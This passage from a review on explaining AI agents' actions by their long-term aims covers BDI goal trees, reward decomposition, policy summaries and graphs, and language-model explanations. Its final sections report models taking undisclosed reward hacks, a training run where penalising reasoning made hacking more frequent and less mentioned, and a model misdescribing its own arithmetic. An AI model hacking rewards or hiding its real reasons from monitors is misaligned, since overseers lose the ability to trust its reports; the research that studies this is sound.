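The explanation changes when the question is about a higher point in the tree. If the operator asks why the robot took the short route, the explanation no longer includes the beam's weight or the preference for lifting, which leaves four reasons. The tree contains no reason for the robot's goal of saving lives, and only the designers can explain it.

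### One event at three levels of detail

The answer also depends on how technical the question is. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, use the example of a household robot that fetches beer but must respect a daily limit. The robot refuses a request, and three people ask why:

- The owner learns that the request would break the daily limit. This is the *domain level*.
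- A software designer learns that the goal of bringing a beer had failed and that the robot was following its plan for handling this failure. This is the *design level*.
- A programmer sees the reasoning cycles, the plan the program selected and the message it sent. This is the *implementation level*.

These levels differ in vocabulary and detail, but not in how far they trace an action towards a purpose. Yan and colleagues also require the levels to be coherent with each other. If one event explains another at a higher level, the lower-level events behind the first must help explain those behind the second. Their prototype produces explanations at the two lower levels, and they leave the owner's level to future work.

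The printed code shows why someone might need the lowest level. The limit is ten beers, but the robot refuses only when the day's count is above ten. It would serve an eleventh beer, then refuse the twelfth with the message that it may not serve more than ten. The owner's explanation is slightly wrong, and the coherence rule doesn't detect the mistake because it checks only which events explain which.

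### Why this rather than that?

People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the earlier method to questions such as "Why did you lift the beam rather than cut it?" The alternative, here cutting, is called the *foil*. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for what the agent actually did, unlike a counterfactual.

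The method treats the foil as a filter. Let $A(x)$ be the set of goals above an action $x$ in the tree. A full explanation of $x$ draws on all of $A(x)$. A contrastive explanation with the foil $f$ draws only on

$$A(x) \setminus A(f),$$

the goals that lie above $x$ but not above $f$. It also includes the choice made at the lowest goal they share, because that is where the two options part. The conditions for earlier actions drop out too, on the assumption that the questioner found nothing strange until $x$.

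Lifting and cutting share every goal above them, so only the choice at "clear the path" is left to explain. The table shows what is left to explain for two foils.

| Reason | Why lift the beam? | Rather than cut it? | Rather than take the long route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: save lives | Yes | No | No |
| Goal: take the short route | Yes | No | Yes |
| The beam weighs less than 40 kilograms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
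| The passage is stable | Yes | No | Yes |
| No crew is nearby | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lifting is preferable to cutting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The short route is preferable to the long one | Yes | No | Yes |

When the foil is cutting, the explanation shrinks from seven reasons to two. When the foil is the long route, it shrinks only to six, and two of those (the absence of a crew and the preference for lifting) are unrelated to the long route. The filter works best when the two options diverge low in the tree.

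Winikoff tested how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, using 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once full explanations had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became. If the questioner doesn't name a foil (the alternative to compare the action with), the method keeps every reason that would appear for at least one possible foil, so the answer can be longer.

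### Did the explanations help people?

Winikoff then ran an online survey and received 161 responses. He removed 30 for failed attention checks and 27 for inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104. Participants read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones and a third received none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and chose between them.

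People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant difference in the remaining two. The groups that received explanations didn't differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality or level of detail.

Trust, however, was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations it was 3.0 for one system and 3.17 for the other (the paper isn't consistent about which is which). Both differences were statistically significant. In two of the six scenarios, people who received contrastive explanations were also more confident that the system had acted correctly. They felt they understood the system better in only one scenario, and with six tests that could easily be chance.

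Explanations had no clear benefit. Without one, median trust was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, not significantly different from trust with either kind of explanation. In two scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex reduce trust.

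The materials may be partly responsible. In one scenario, the drone has agreed to guide a rescuer but flies towards a charging station because its battery is low. The contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. Most people would want to know why it had left the rescuer, so charging was a poor guess at the foil. This was one of the scenarios in which people preferred the full explanation. In two other scenarios, the full explanation as printed gives the drone's task as guiding a rescuer when it was delivering supplies. This error could have lowered the full-explanation group's trust.

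The study also measured trust in systems that behaved sensibly every time, so it can't show whether these explanations would help people notice a system pursuing the wrong goal.

### Which part of the tree do people want?

Researchers have studied whether goals or beliefs better explain an agent's actions since about 2010, and the early results conflicted. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* (Harbers, Broekens and colleagues) reports three small studies of characters in training simulations. In the first, eight navy instructors mostly chose goals as explanations. For actions that were steps in a sequence, 51% of their choices were the goal the action directly served and 28% were the belief that made the action possible. In the second, twenty people with no experience of firefighting tended to choose beliefs, which made up 85% of their choices when the action was one of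 several options. In the third, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated goals above beliefs, though neither scored highly.

Harbers and colleagues suggest that experts look for the bigger picture while novices need facts they can't guess. This is only a plausible reading, because the tasks differed as well as the people. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues concluded from the pancake study that the goal directly above an action is the best default explanation, but that every action seems to need at least one more element. Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues later compared children with adults in *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (2017). Both groups preferred goals to beliefs, adults more strongly, according to a summary in TU Delft's *Types of explanations*.

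Larger and newer studies support combining goals with beliefs. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of a household robot's actions. The median rating out of 49 was 42 for a goal with a belief, 38 for a belief alone, 36 for a goal alone and 20 for restating the action. The difference between a belief alone and a goal alone was not significant.

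Preferences between options seem to matter even more, and the early studies had not offered them. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, described a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its owner a bus ticket. Including a preference, such as choosing the bus because it is fastest, multiplied the odds that people favoured an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.3 for beliefs and 1.7 for goals. "In order to" links made explanations less popular, but only one explanation contained them, and it was also the longest.

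A distant goal can be almost useless as an explanation by itself. Wang and colleagues showed 33 people a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. The high-level goal scored 1.59 out of 5 for usefulness, and the specific circumstances behind the action scored 4.38. Participants already knew the robot's task, so they learned little from the goal. They also wanted explanations mainly when the robot surprised them. These results suggest that no level of the tree is best for everyone, and that a useful answer supplies what the listener can't already infer.

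### Real goals, but in few systems

The main strength of this approach is that the goals in the explanation are the ones the program uses. In a BDI agent, an engineer can look up what Dazeley's scheme describes as the agent's motives. If "reach the victim" is above "lift the beam" in the robot's tree, removing "reach the victim" means the robot no longer lifts the beam, unless another goal requires it. By contrast, the game-playing agent in the DARPA programme seemed to be avoiding enemies, but its moves didn't consistently depend on them.

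Even so, programmers name the goals, and a goal called "save lives" could sit above plans that save nobody. Harbers and colleagues also point out that two differently structured trees can produce the same behaviour but different explanations, so designers need to choose goals and beliefs that will mean something to users.

The main limit is that most current AI systems, including language models, have no built-in tree of goals that an explainer could read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces BDI agents to the tradition of logical reasoning and notes that developers increasingly use language models for assistants.

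Hybrid designs keep the tree for the most important decisions. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), a BDI agent makes the main decisions, such as where to go next, and machine learning handles narrower jobs such as recognising objects. All information passes through the part of the system that decides and explains, so nothing relevant is missing from the record. But if a neural network classifies the passage as stable, the tree shows only how the robot used that belief. Explaining the network's classification still requires an attribution or another local method, with the uncertainty that involves.

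Other hybrids include language models. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) reports that researchers have done little so far to combine them with BDI-style toolkits. One of its examples, ChatBDI, uses a language model as the interface between people and BDI agents, so the tree still determines the decisions. Another project bases the reasoning cycle on a language model, which may make the choice between options unreadable. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) classifies hybrids of BDI and language models as research prototypes.

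Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey propose a design pattern that programmers can use in any kind of agent to explain, for instance, why it pursued a particular goal. Programmers have to plan for explanation while building the agent. If an agent learned its behaviour without explicit goals, researchers have to infer its goals from what it does.

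## How is an action explained by the long-term aims of an agent that learned its behaviour?

Reinforcement learning gives an agent a policy, and often estimates of the reward each action will bring, but not a list of goals. Researchers who can inspect the agent's internals may infer its aims from those estimates. Otherwise they have to infer them from its behaviour. The estimates are usually better evidence, because many agents choose their actions by comparing them. But they predict reward, and an agent's reward can differ from its goal.

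### Splitting up the expected reward

Suppose the rescue robot's designers score it on help for the victim, time spent and risk of damage. Most training methods add such scores together, so the robot learns a single total for each action. *Reward decomposition* keeps the scores apart and learns a separate estimate for each. When rubble blocks the way, the estimates might look like this:

| | Victim | Time | Risk | Total |
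|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the rubble | +8 | −3 | 0 | +5 |
| Go round | +5 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Difference | +3 | −2 | +1 | +2 |

The robot clears the rubble because clearing has a total score 2 higher. As the bottom row shows, clearing scores 3 higher for the victim and 1 higher on safety, but 2 lower on time.

In symbols, the action value is a sum over the kinds of reward $c$, and the explanation is the difference in each part between the chosen action $a_1$ and the alternative $a_2$:

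$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q^{\pi}_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q^{\pi}_c(s,a_1) - Q^{\pi}_c(s,a_2).$$

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, used these differences to explain why an agent chose one action over another. Some games have more than ten kinds of reward, which is a lot to read at every step, so they also defined a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 2 and the victim's +3 is enough by itself, so the explanation leaves out risk. It then adds the fewest disadvantages that show why each listed advantage is necessary, in this case time. An operator would read that the robot cleared the rubble because the benefit to the victim outweighed the delay. If the time difference were −3.5, the robot would still clear the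 rubble, by a margin of 0.5, but the explanation would have to include risk.

These numbers explain the choice only if each part predicts what the agent will actually do next. An earlier training method, the *hybrid reward architecture* (HRA), fails this condition because it learns each part as if the agent would pursue only that kind of reward from then on. In a small grid game with cliffs, gold and treasure, an HRA agent stood next to the treasure but kept walking into a wall, and collected neither the treasure nor the gold. The separate estimates showed that it avoided the treasure because taking it would end the game, while any other action seemed to leave both rewards available for later.

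Juozapaitis and colleagues instead adapted a learning rule that updates every part with the action the whole agent would choose next:

$$Q_c(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^{+}), \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a').$$

The arrow means training moves the estimate towards the value on the right, and $s'$ is the state that follows. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores its estimates in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a simple network came very close to the exact values in the grid game.

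The second test was Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. Besides rewards for landing and penalties for crashing, the game gives *shaping rewards*, which guide learning by rewarding steps such as getting closer to the pad or slowing down. Near the ground, the shaping rewards for distance and speed almost entirely determined which action the agent chose, even though one would expect the crash penalty to matter most there. The agent did land safely, so "to land safely" fairly describes what its actions achieved, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose one action over another.

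The separate estimates also showed that some HRA agents wrongly predicted large positive values from penalties, which can only reduce reward. Small errors early in training had fed back into later updates and grown. Someone looking only at the total would probably have missed this.

The sizes of the rewards are a poor substitute for the agent's estimates of future reward. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pac-Man with 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 or more for a ghost. An agent with these rewards concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, whereas a designer who read only the list of rewards would have expected it to concentrate on ghosts.

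Reward decomposition links a single decision to the long-term outcomes behind it, but does not describe how the robot treats rubble in general. It covers only the kinds of reward that the designers separated before training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside the value estimates. Reward decomposition also doesn't show when outcomes are expected, so the +8 for the victim could mean help in two minutes or a greater benefit in twenty. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* that value estimates discard this information, and they instead explain an action by the sequence of outcomes expected to follow it.

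### Showing the moments that matter most

Most footage of the robot's missions would show it driving along corridors, so an operator who wants to know how it behaves in general can watch a *strategy summary*, a short selection of clips. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects the clips using the importance measure described earlier, the value of the best action minus the value of the worst. For the robot at the rubble, this is 5 − 3 = 2.

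The program runs the agent through many simulations and calculates the importance of each state the agent reaches. It keeps the most important states, with some of the steps before and after each. In the experiments, it selected five clips of 40 steps each from 50 games, with a minimum gap between clips. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important, which keeps the summary from filling with similar clips.

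Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, so they knew which was best. They showed 40 people clips of two agents at a time and asked which should play on their behalf. The odds of picking the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled people, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied summaries raised the odds again, by a factor of about four, but only when people compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart.

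People's confidence didn't reliably follow their accuracy. In one comparison, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers can't tell what a short summary has left out.

The importance measure can rate a step highly because of a bad action that the agent is nowhere near choosing. Suppose the robot drives along a corridor beside an open shaft. Driving on is worth 4, waiting 3.9, and driving into the shaft −50. Every step in the corridor then has an importance of 54, so the summary would show the robot driving past a shaft it never comes close to entering. Septon and colleagues avoided this problem in Pac-Man by subtracting the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. For the robot, this would reduce the corridor's importance to 0.1 and leave the rubble's at 2. Both versions rely on the agent's own estimates,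 so they may select the wrong moments if the agent is badly trained.

HIGHLIGHTS shows an agent's policy through clips of single moments. It uses long-term reward to select the moments, but the clips don't state the agent's aim, so viewers have to infer it. *Toward robust policy summarization*, by Lage, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, describes earlier work that chose examples on the assumption that people infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. The best selection also depends on the viewer's question. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) found that people compared two agents better when they saw clips of situations in which the agents would act differently than when they saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each.

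### Naming the action that becomes possible

People often explain an action by what it allows someone to do later. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a study in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II. They mentioned time, especially what the agent would do next, more than anything except the agent's actions and the features of the game. A typical explanation was that the agent wanted barracks so that it could train soldiers and attack. Psychologists call this an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C.

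The researchers built explanations of the same shape from three components:

1. A causal graph records how actions change the situation and how those changes lead to reward.
2. A small decision tree imitates the agent's choices, and the conditions along one branch give the immediate reasons for an action.
3. A neural network, which learns from recorded sequences of play, predicts the *distal action*, the later action that depends most on the present one.

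The explanation might be that rubble blocks the passage, and clearing it lets the robot give first aid, which serves its goal of saving victims. This connects the action to a plan and a goal.

The three components differ in how closely they reflect the agent. The tree is a surrogate that predicted the agent's next action 97% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 73% of the time in Lunar Lander and 68% for a simulated walking robot. When it predicts the wrong action, the conditions on its branch are very unlikely to be the agent's reasons. The causal graph describes the environment, so it may correctly show that clearing rubble makes first aid possible even if the agent clears rubble for some other reason. The stated goal is just the reward at the end of the chain.

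To test the explanations, the researchers recruited 90 people and used three scenarios built in StarCraft II. In two of them, participants predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they had to construct a series of buildings with the agent and chose their own next action to help. Each participant went through all three scenarios, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations, and which scenario had which kind varied between participants. The causal explanations gave a reason and a goal but no later action. The table shows the share of correct answers.

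| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% (the paper gives both) | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were clearly better than no explanation in every scenario, but clearly better than causal explanations only in the building task. That makes sense, because someone helping another person needs to know which action will make the next step possible. The distal explanations also contained extra detail, such as how many soldiers the agent needed before attacking, so mentioning the later action may not be the only reason they did better.

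### Mapping behaviour as a graph

Researchers can build a *policy graph* from only a record of what the agent did, whereas all the methods so far use information from training or from inside the agent. They describe each situation with a short list of facts, such as whether the robot is beside the victim. They then count how often each situation occurs and how often each action and next situation follow it. These counts give a network of situations with a probability on every link.

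Early policy graphs could show the immediate conditions for an action, for instance that the robot lifts when a slab is in front of it. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, extended them to cover aims. They borrow terms from belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Programmers write goals into those agents, but here an observer proposes each *desire* as a hypothesis to test. A desire $d$ consists of a set of states $S_d$ and an action $a_d$ that would fulfil the desire in those states. For the robot, the states could be all those in which it is beside a victim, and the action could be giving first aid.

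The strength of an *intention* is the chance that the agent will fulfil the desire, starting from its present state:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p} P(p)\; P\bigl(a_d \mid \text{last state of } p\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every path $p$ from $s$ to a state in $S_d$, except paths that fulfil the desire along the way. $P(p)$ is the product of the probabilities on the path's links. Because paths can loop for ever, the program works backwards from $S_d$ and stops when the contributions become tiny.

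Suppose observers have watched the robot on many missions and recorded this:

| Situation | What happens next | Chance of first aid |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the victim | Gives first aid in 90% of cases, otherwise leaves for good | 0.90 |
| Cleared passage | Reaches the victim in 80% of cases, otherwise leaves for good | 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Long way round | Reaches the victim in 50% of cases, otherwise leaves for good | 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 |
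| At the slab | Lifts it in 80% of cases, otherwise goes the long way round | 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.45 ≈ 0.67 |

The user also sets a *commitment threshold*, the lowest chance at which they would say the agent has the intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot at the slab intends to give first aid. If it then sets off the long way round, the chance falls below 0.5 and it no longer has that intention.

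The program uses the graph to answer *what*, *how* and *why* questions. It answers *what* the robot intends at the slab by listing every desire whose chance is above the threshold. It answers *how* by following the links to the states with the highest chances: lift the slab, drive through, give first aid. It can also generate many possible continuations and count how many fail. It answers *why* the robot lifts the slab by calculating how much lifting changes the chance, here from 0.67 to 0.72. If an action lowers the chance on average but sometimes raises it, the program presents the action as a gamble and gives the probability and size of the gain. If neither explanation applies, the program treats the action as unintentional with respect to the desires on the list.

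In these answers to "why", the more consistently an agent takes a necessary step, the less the step appears to contribute. If the robot lifted the slab every time, the chance at the slab would already be 0.72, and lifting would add nothing. In an example from the paper, an agent in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked stood at a pot of finished soup, holding a dish. Its chance of delivering soup was 0.82, and the plan was to pick up the soup, go right, go down and deliver. The program calculated that picking up the soup was expected to raise the chance by 0.01, although nobody can deliver soup without picking it up. Measuring how necessary a step is requires knowing what would happen without it, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that observed statistics alone can't answer such counterfactual questions.

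They evaluate a graph with two measures. *Interpretability* is the share of time in which the agent has at least one intention above the threshold, and *reliability* is the average chance that such an intention will be fulfilled. Raising the threshold makes the intentions more reliable but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

The researchers built graphs for Overcooked from 1,500 games per agent and tested desires such as delivering soup and adding an onion to a pot. In the best case, an agent had an intention 77% of the time, with a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In a simpler kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only about 15% of the time. An agent that acted at random also had high reliability, because it sometimes reached a position from which success was likely, but this happened less than 0.1% of the time. Reliability therefore needs to be reported together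 with how often an agent has an intention.

Both figures are calculated from the graph's own probabilities, not by counting fulfilled intentions in new games, so they depend on how well the graph represents the agent. One result suggests that they can fail to reflect a serious mismatch between graph and agent. The researchers tested some graphs by using the recorded probabilities to choose each action in a game. For one agent, a graph that ignored the partner's position apparently scored nothing, while the original pair averaged 108 points. Adding the partner's position brought the score back to normal, but the measures of interpretability and reliability hardly differed between the graphs.

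A graph can still help find faults. In one game, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps, while both pots were full of soup and its partner was not passing it a plate. An agent on the other side of the same kitchen couldn't reach a pot or the serving area, so none of the proposed desires fitted it. The researchers suggest testing other desires, such as putting an onion on the counter for the partner.

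The policy graph connects more levels than the other four methods, since the same probabilities describe the whole policy, a plan, an intention and the reason for one action. But the observer supplies the list of desires, so the graph can't reveal an aim that nobody thought to include.

### Letting a language model narrate

A language model can propose an aim without a list. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, introduced a method with three steps:

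1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent.
2. For the decision in question, extract the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the chosen action.
3. Give a language model those conditions, a description of the task and a few worked examples, and ask it to explain the action.

The conditions can reveal the agent's strategy. If the path checks only whether rooms are unexplored, even when rubble is visible, the agent is probably exploring. The method thus links a single decision to a strategy and a goal. Users can also ask follow-up questions, such as what the agent would do if something were different.

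The researchers tested it in a simulation in which an engineer, who clears rubble, and a medic, who treats victims, search 20 rooms. They had programmed the agents, so they knew the right answers. Under the *Rescue* strategy, agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under *Search*, they explore every room first. A person checked whether GPT-4 had identified the exact goal, such as the rubble in a particular room. For comparison, GPT-4 also explained actions without the tree, either from recorded examples of the agent's behaviour or from the current situation alone. The 2023 paper and its successor, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), report the same figures, each based on 20 decisions.

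| Strategy and situation | Tree conditions | Recorded examples | Situation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, goal more than one step away | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Rescue, action fits both strategies | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Search, goal more than one step away | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Search, goal one step away | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Search, action fits both strategies | 35% | 0% | 0% |

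Long-term goals were harder under both strategies, especially Search. Under Search, GPT-4 still named the right strategy in 90% of cases and the right type of goal, such as an unexplored room, in 75%, but it mostly failed to say which room. The tree's conditions probably fit several destinations. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these percentages may understate what the method can do today, but even a stronger model can't identify the destination if the available information doesn't determine it.

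The conditions were less useful for looking beyond the current action. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation, and it was right between 80% and 95% of the time, except when a Rescue agent was about to reach its goal. Accuracy was then 40%, because the conditions for finishing one job contain little about the next.

The explanations also helped people predict the agent's next move. In a study with 29 participants, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on recorded examples. An explanation based on the wrong strategy can apparently be worse than none. Yet participants did not clearly prefer the better explanations. Some noticed that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but rated it just as highly, because it would have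 been valid for a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably detect statements that the language model had made up.

### When several goals fit the same behaviour

The hardest cases for GPT-4 were actions that fitted both strategies. In one example from the paper, the engineer moves one room east, which an agent would do whether it was going to clear rubble or explore. Without the tree's conditions, GPT-4 nearly always gave Rescue as the strategy, so it did well when the agent was rescuing but never identified the Search strategy. Its success with Rescue agents came largely from prior expectations about what such an agent should be doing.

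The engineer's next move would have settled the question, because the two strategies differ at that point. But watching for longer doesn't always help. Suppose the victim has been the warmest thing in the building on every mission so far. A robot that seeks victims and a robot that seeks warmth would have behaved identically, so we couldn't tell which aim a robot has even from a perfect record of its past behaviour.

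Rewards are just as hard to recover from behaviour. If the designers doubled every number in the robot's table, clearing the rubble would be worth 4 more than going round it, instead of 2 more, but the robot would do exactly the same thing. Two rewards can also differ only in situations that have never arisen. An inferred goal may therefore be only a convenient summary of what the agent has done.

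Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues think people attribute intentions to agents anyway, and they want to make those attributions testable. Zhang and colleagues say nothing guarantees that their explanations match the agent's actual decision process. They compare these explanations to the way people explain pets, where a rough account is useful if it predicts what the animal will do.

If we judge explanations by their predictions, we should test them in new situations, because competing accounts of an agent's aims predict the same behaviour in familiar ones. An experimenter could put a heater in an empty room and see where the robot goes. One of the Overcooked agents ended up in a new situation by accident. It was holding soup beside the serving area, with an onion on the counter in front of it, which had never happened in its recorded games. An agent that aimed to deliver soup should have turned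 to the serving area, but this one kept turning and trying to interact with the onion's spot on the counter. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear because its partner could then pass plates. If so, "delivering soup" would be an incomplete account of its aims. Alternatively, the agent may have aimed to deliver soup but lacked the skill to do so in an unfamiliar position, and one failure isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

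Intervening on the agent gives more direct evidence. With reward decomposition, an engineer can delete one part of the estimate and see whether the decision changes. Without the victim's part, clearing the rubble is worth −3 and going round is worth −2, so the robot goes round. If the part for time or the part for risk is deleted instead, the robot still clears the rubble. This decision therefore depends on the victim. The test is valid only for the immediate choice, because the remaining estimates are still based on the robot later acting on all three parts. The designers would have to train a robot without the victim's reward to find out how it would behave over a whole mission. Septon and colleagues did something similar when they gave Pac-Man agents different weights for pills and ghosts, which led to different priorities.

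An aim that passes both kinds of test is more than a summary of past behaviour, because it has correctly predicted what the agent does when circumstances or the agent's estimates change. Its predictions can still fail in a situation unlike any the researchers tried. That may matter little to an operator whose robot works in similar buildings every week, but it matters more to one who plans to send the robot somewhere new.

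The tests must also allow for agents that have no such aim. Zhang and colleagues included agents that ignored rubble and victims and moved in a fixed pattern. GPT-4 almost always described these agents as rescuers when it was given recorded examples or the situation alone. It recognised the fixed pattern 80% of the time when it was given the tree's conditions. A policy graph can also show that no intention was found, which happens when every chance is below the threshold. A distal explanation always attributes a goal to the agent, because its causal graph always ends in a reward that the explanation presents as the agent's goal.

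## Can explanations of a language model reach from one answer to lasting goals?

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Like the game-playing agents, it has no built-in list of goals, but unlike them, it can describe its decisions in ordinary language, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token in each layer of the network.

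### What a model writes before it answers

A language model's written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it can look like an explanation because it mentions facts, a plan and a purpose. To test this, researchers can change something in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they can check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran a very small test of this kind. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to the background instructions, giving a small reward for even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The added line clearly caused the change, but nobody could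 have learned this from the answer. The effect was brittle, though, and an answer that is just a number omits the reason without giving a false one.

Training can make such omissions more common. In October 2026, alongside Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Taking a shortcut, also called *reward hacking*, means scoring well without doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%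 to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for talk of cheating would have seen what looked like an improvement. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

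The danger also depends on how well a model can control what it writes there. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this at the model's release because the test did not exist yet.

Finding a motive in a model's written reasoning is therefore better evidence than finding none. Models may also write out less of their reasoning in future. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

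### Tracing one answer through the network

An *attribution graph* traces how a model got from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) presented the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph is a kind of feature attribution, except that most of the features are inside the network.

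A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers find these internal features by training *transcoders*, which imitate parts of the network using a large stock of features, only a few of them active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as Texas. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) used transcoders on GPT-2, an early language model. In the transcoders that imitate how the model decides which earlier tokens to draw on, about 10 to 20 features were active for each token.

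Building a graph then takes five steps:

1. Run the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Add a correction wherever the transcoders fail to reproduce the original network. The corrections go into the graph as *error nodes*, which have no readable meaning.
3. Freeze the model's *attention*, which is how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. The direct effects of features on each other are then simple sums.
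4. Calculate every effect, discard the weak ones and group similar features by hand.
5. Strengthen or suppress some of the features in the original model and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

For the fourth step, let $a_s$ be the activity of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of its connection to a later feature $t$ on this prompt. The input to $t$, apart from a constant, is

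$$u_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the part that comes from error nodes. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ becomes one link in the graph.

Researchers at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to activate features for saying "Austin". Suppose the Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to the "Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If the capital feature contributes 1.2, the Dallas feature directly contributes 0.4 and the error nodes contribute 0.4, then half of the total of 4 comes through Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

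A graph can also show that a model's written explanation is false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph had two parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

However, the method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even for these prompts, the graphs covered only a small part of what the model computed.

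### Why the graphs don't add up to the whole model

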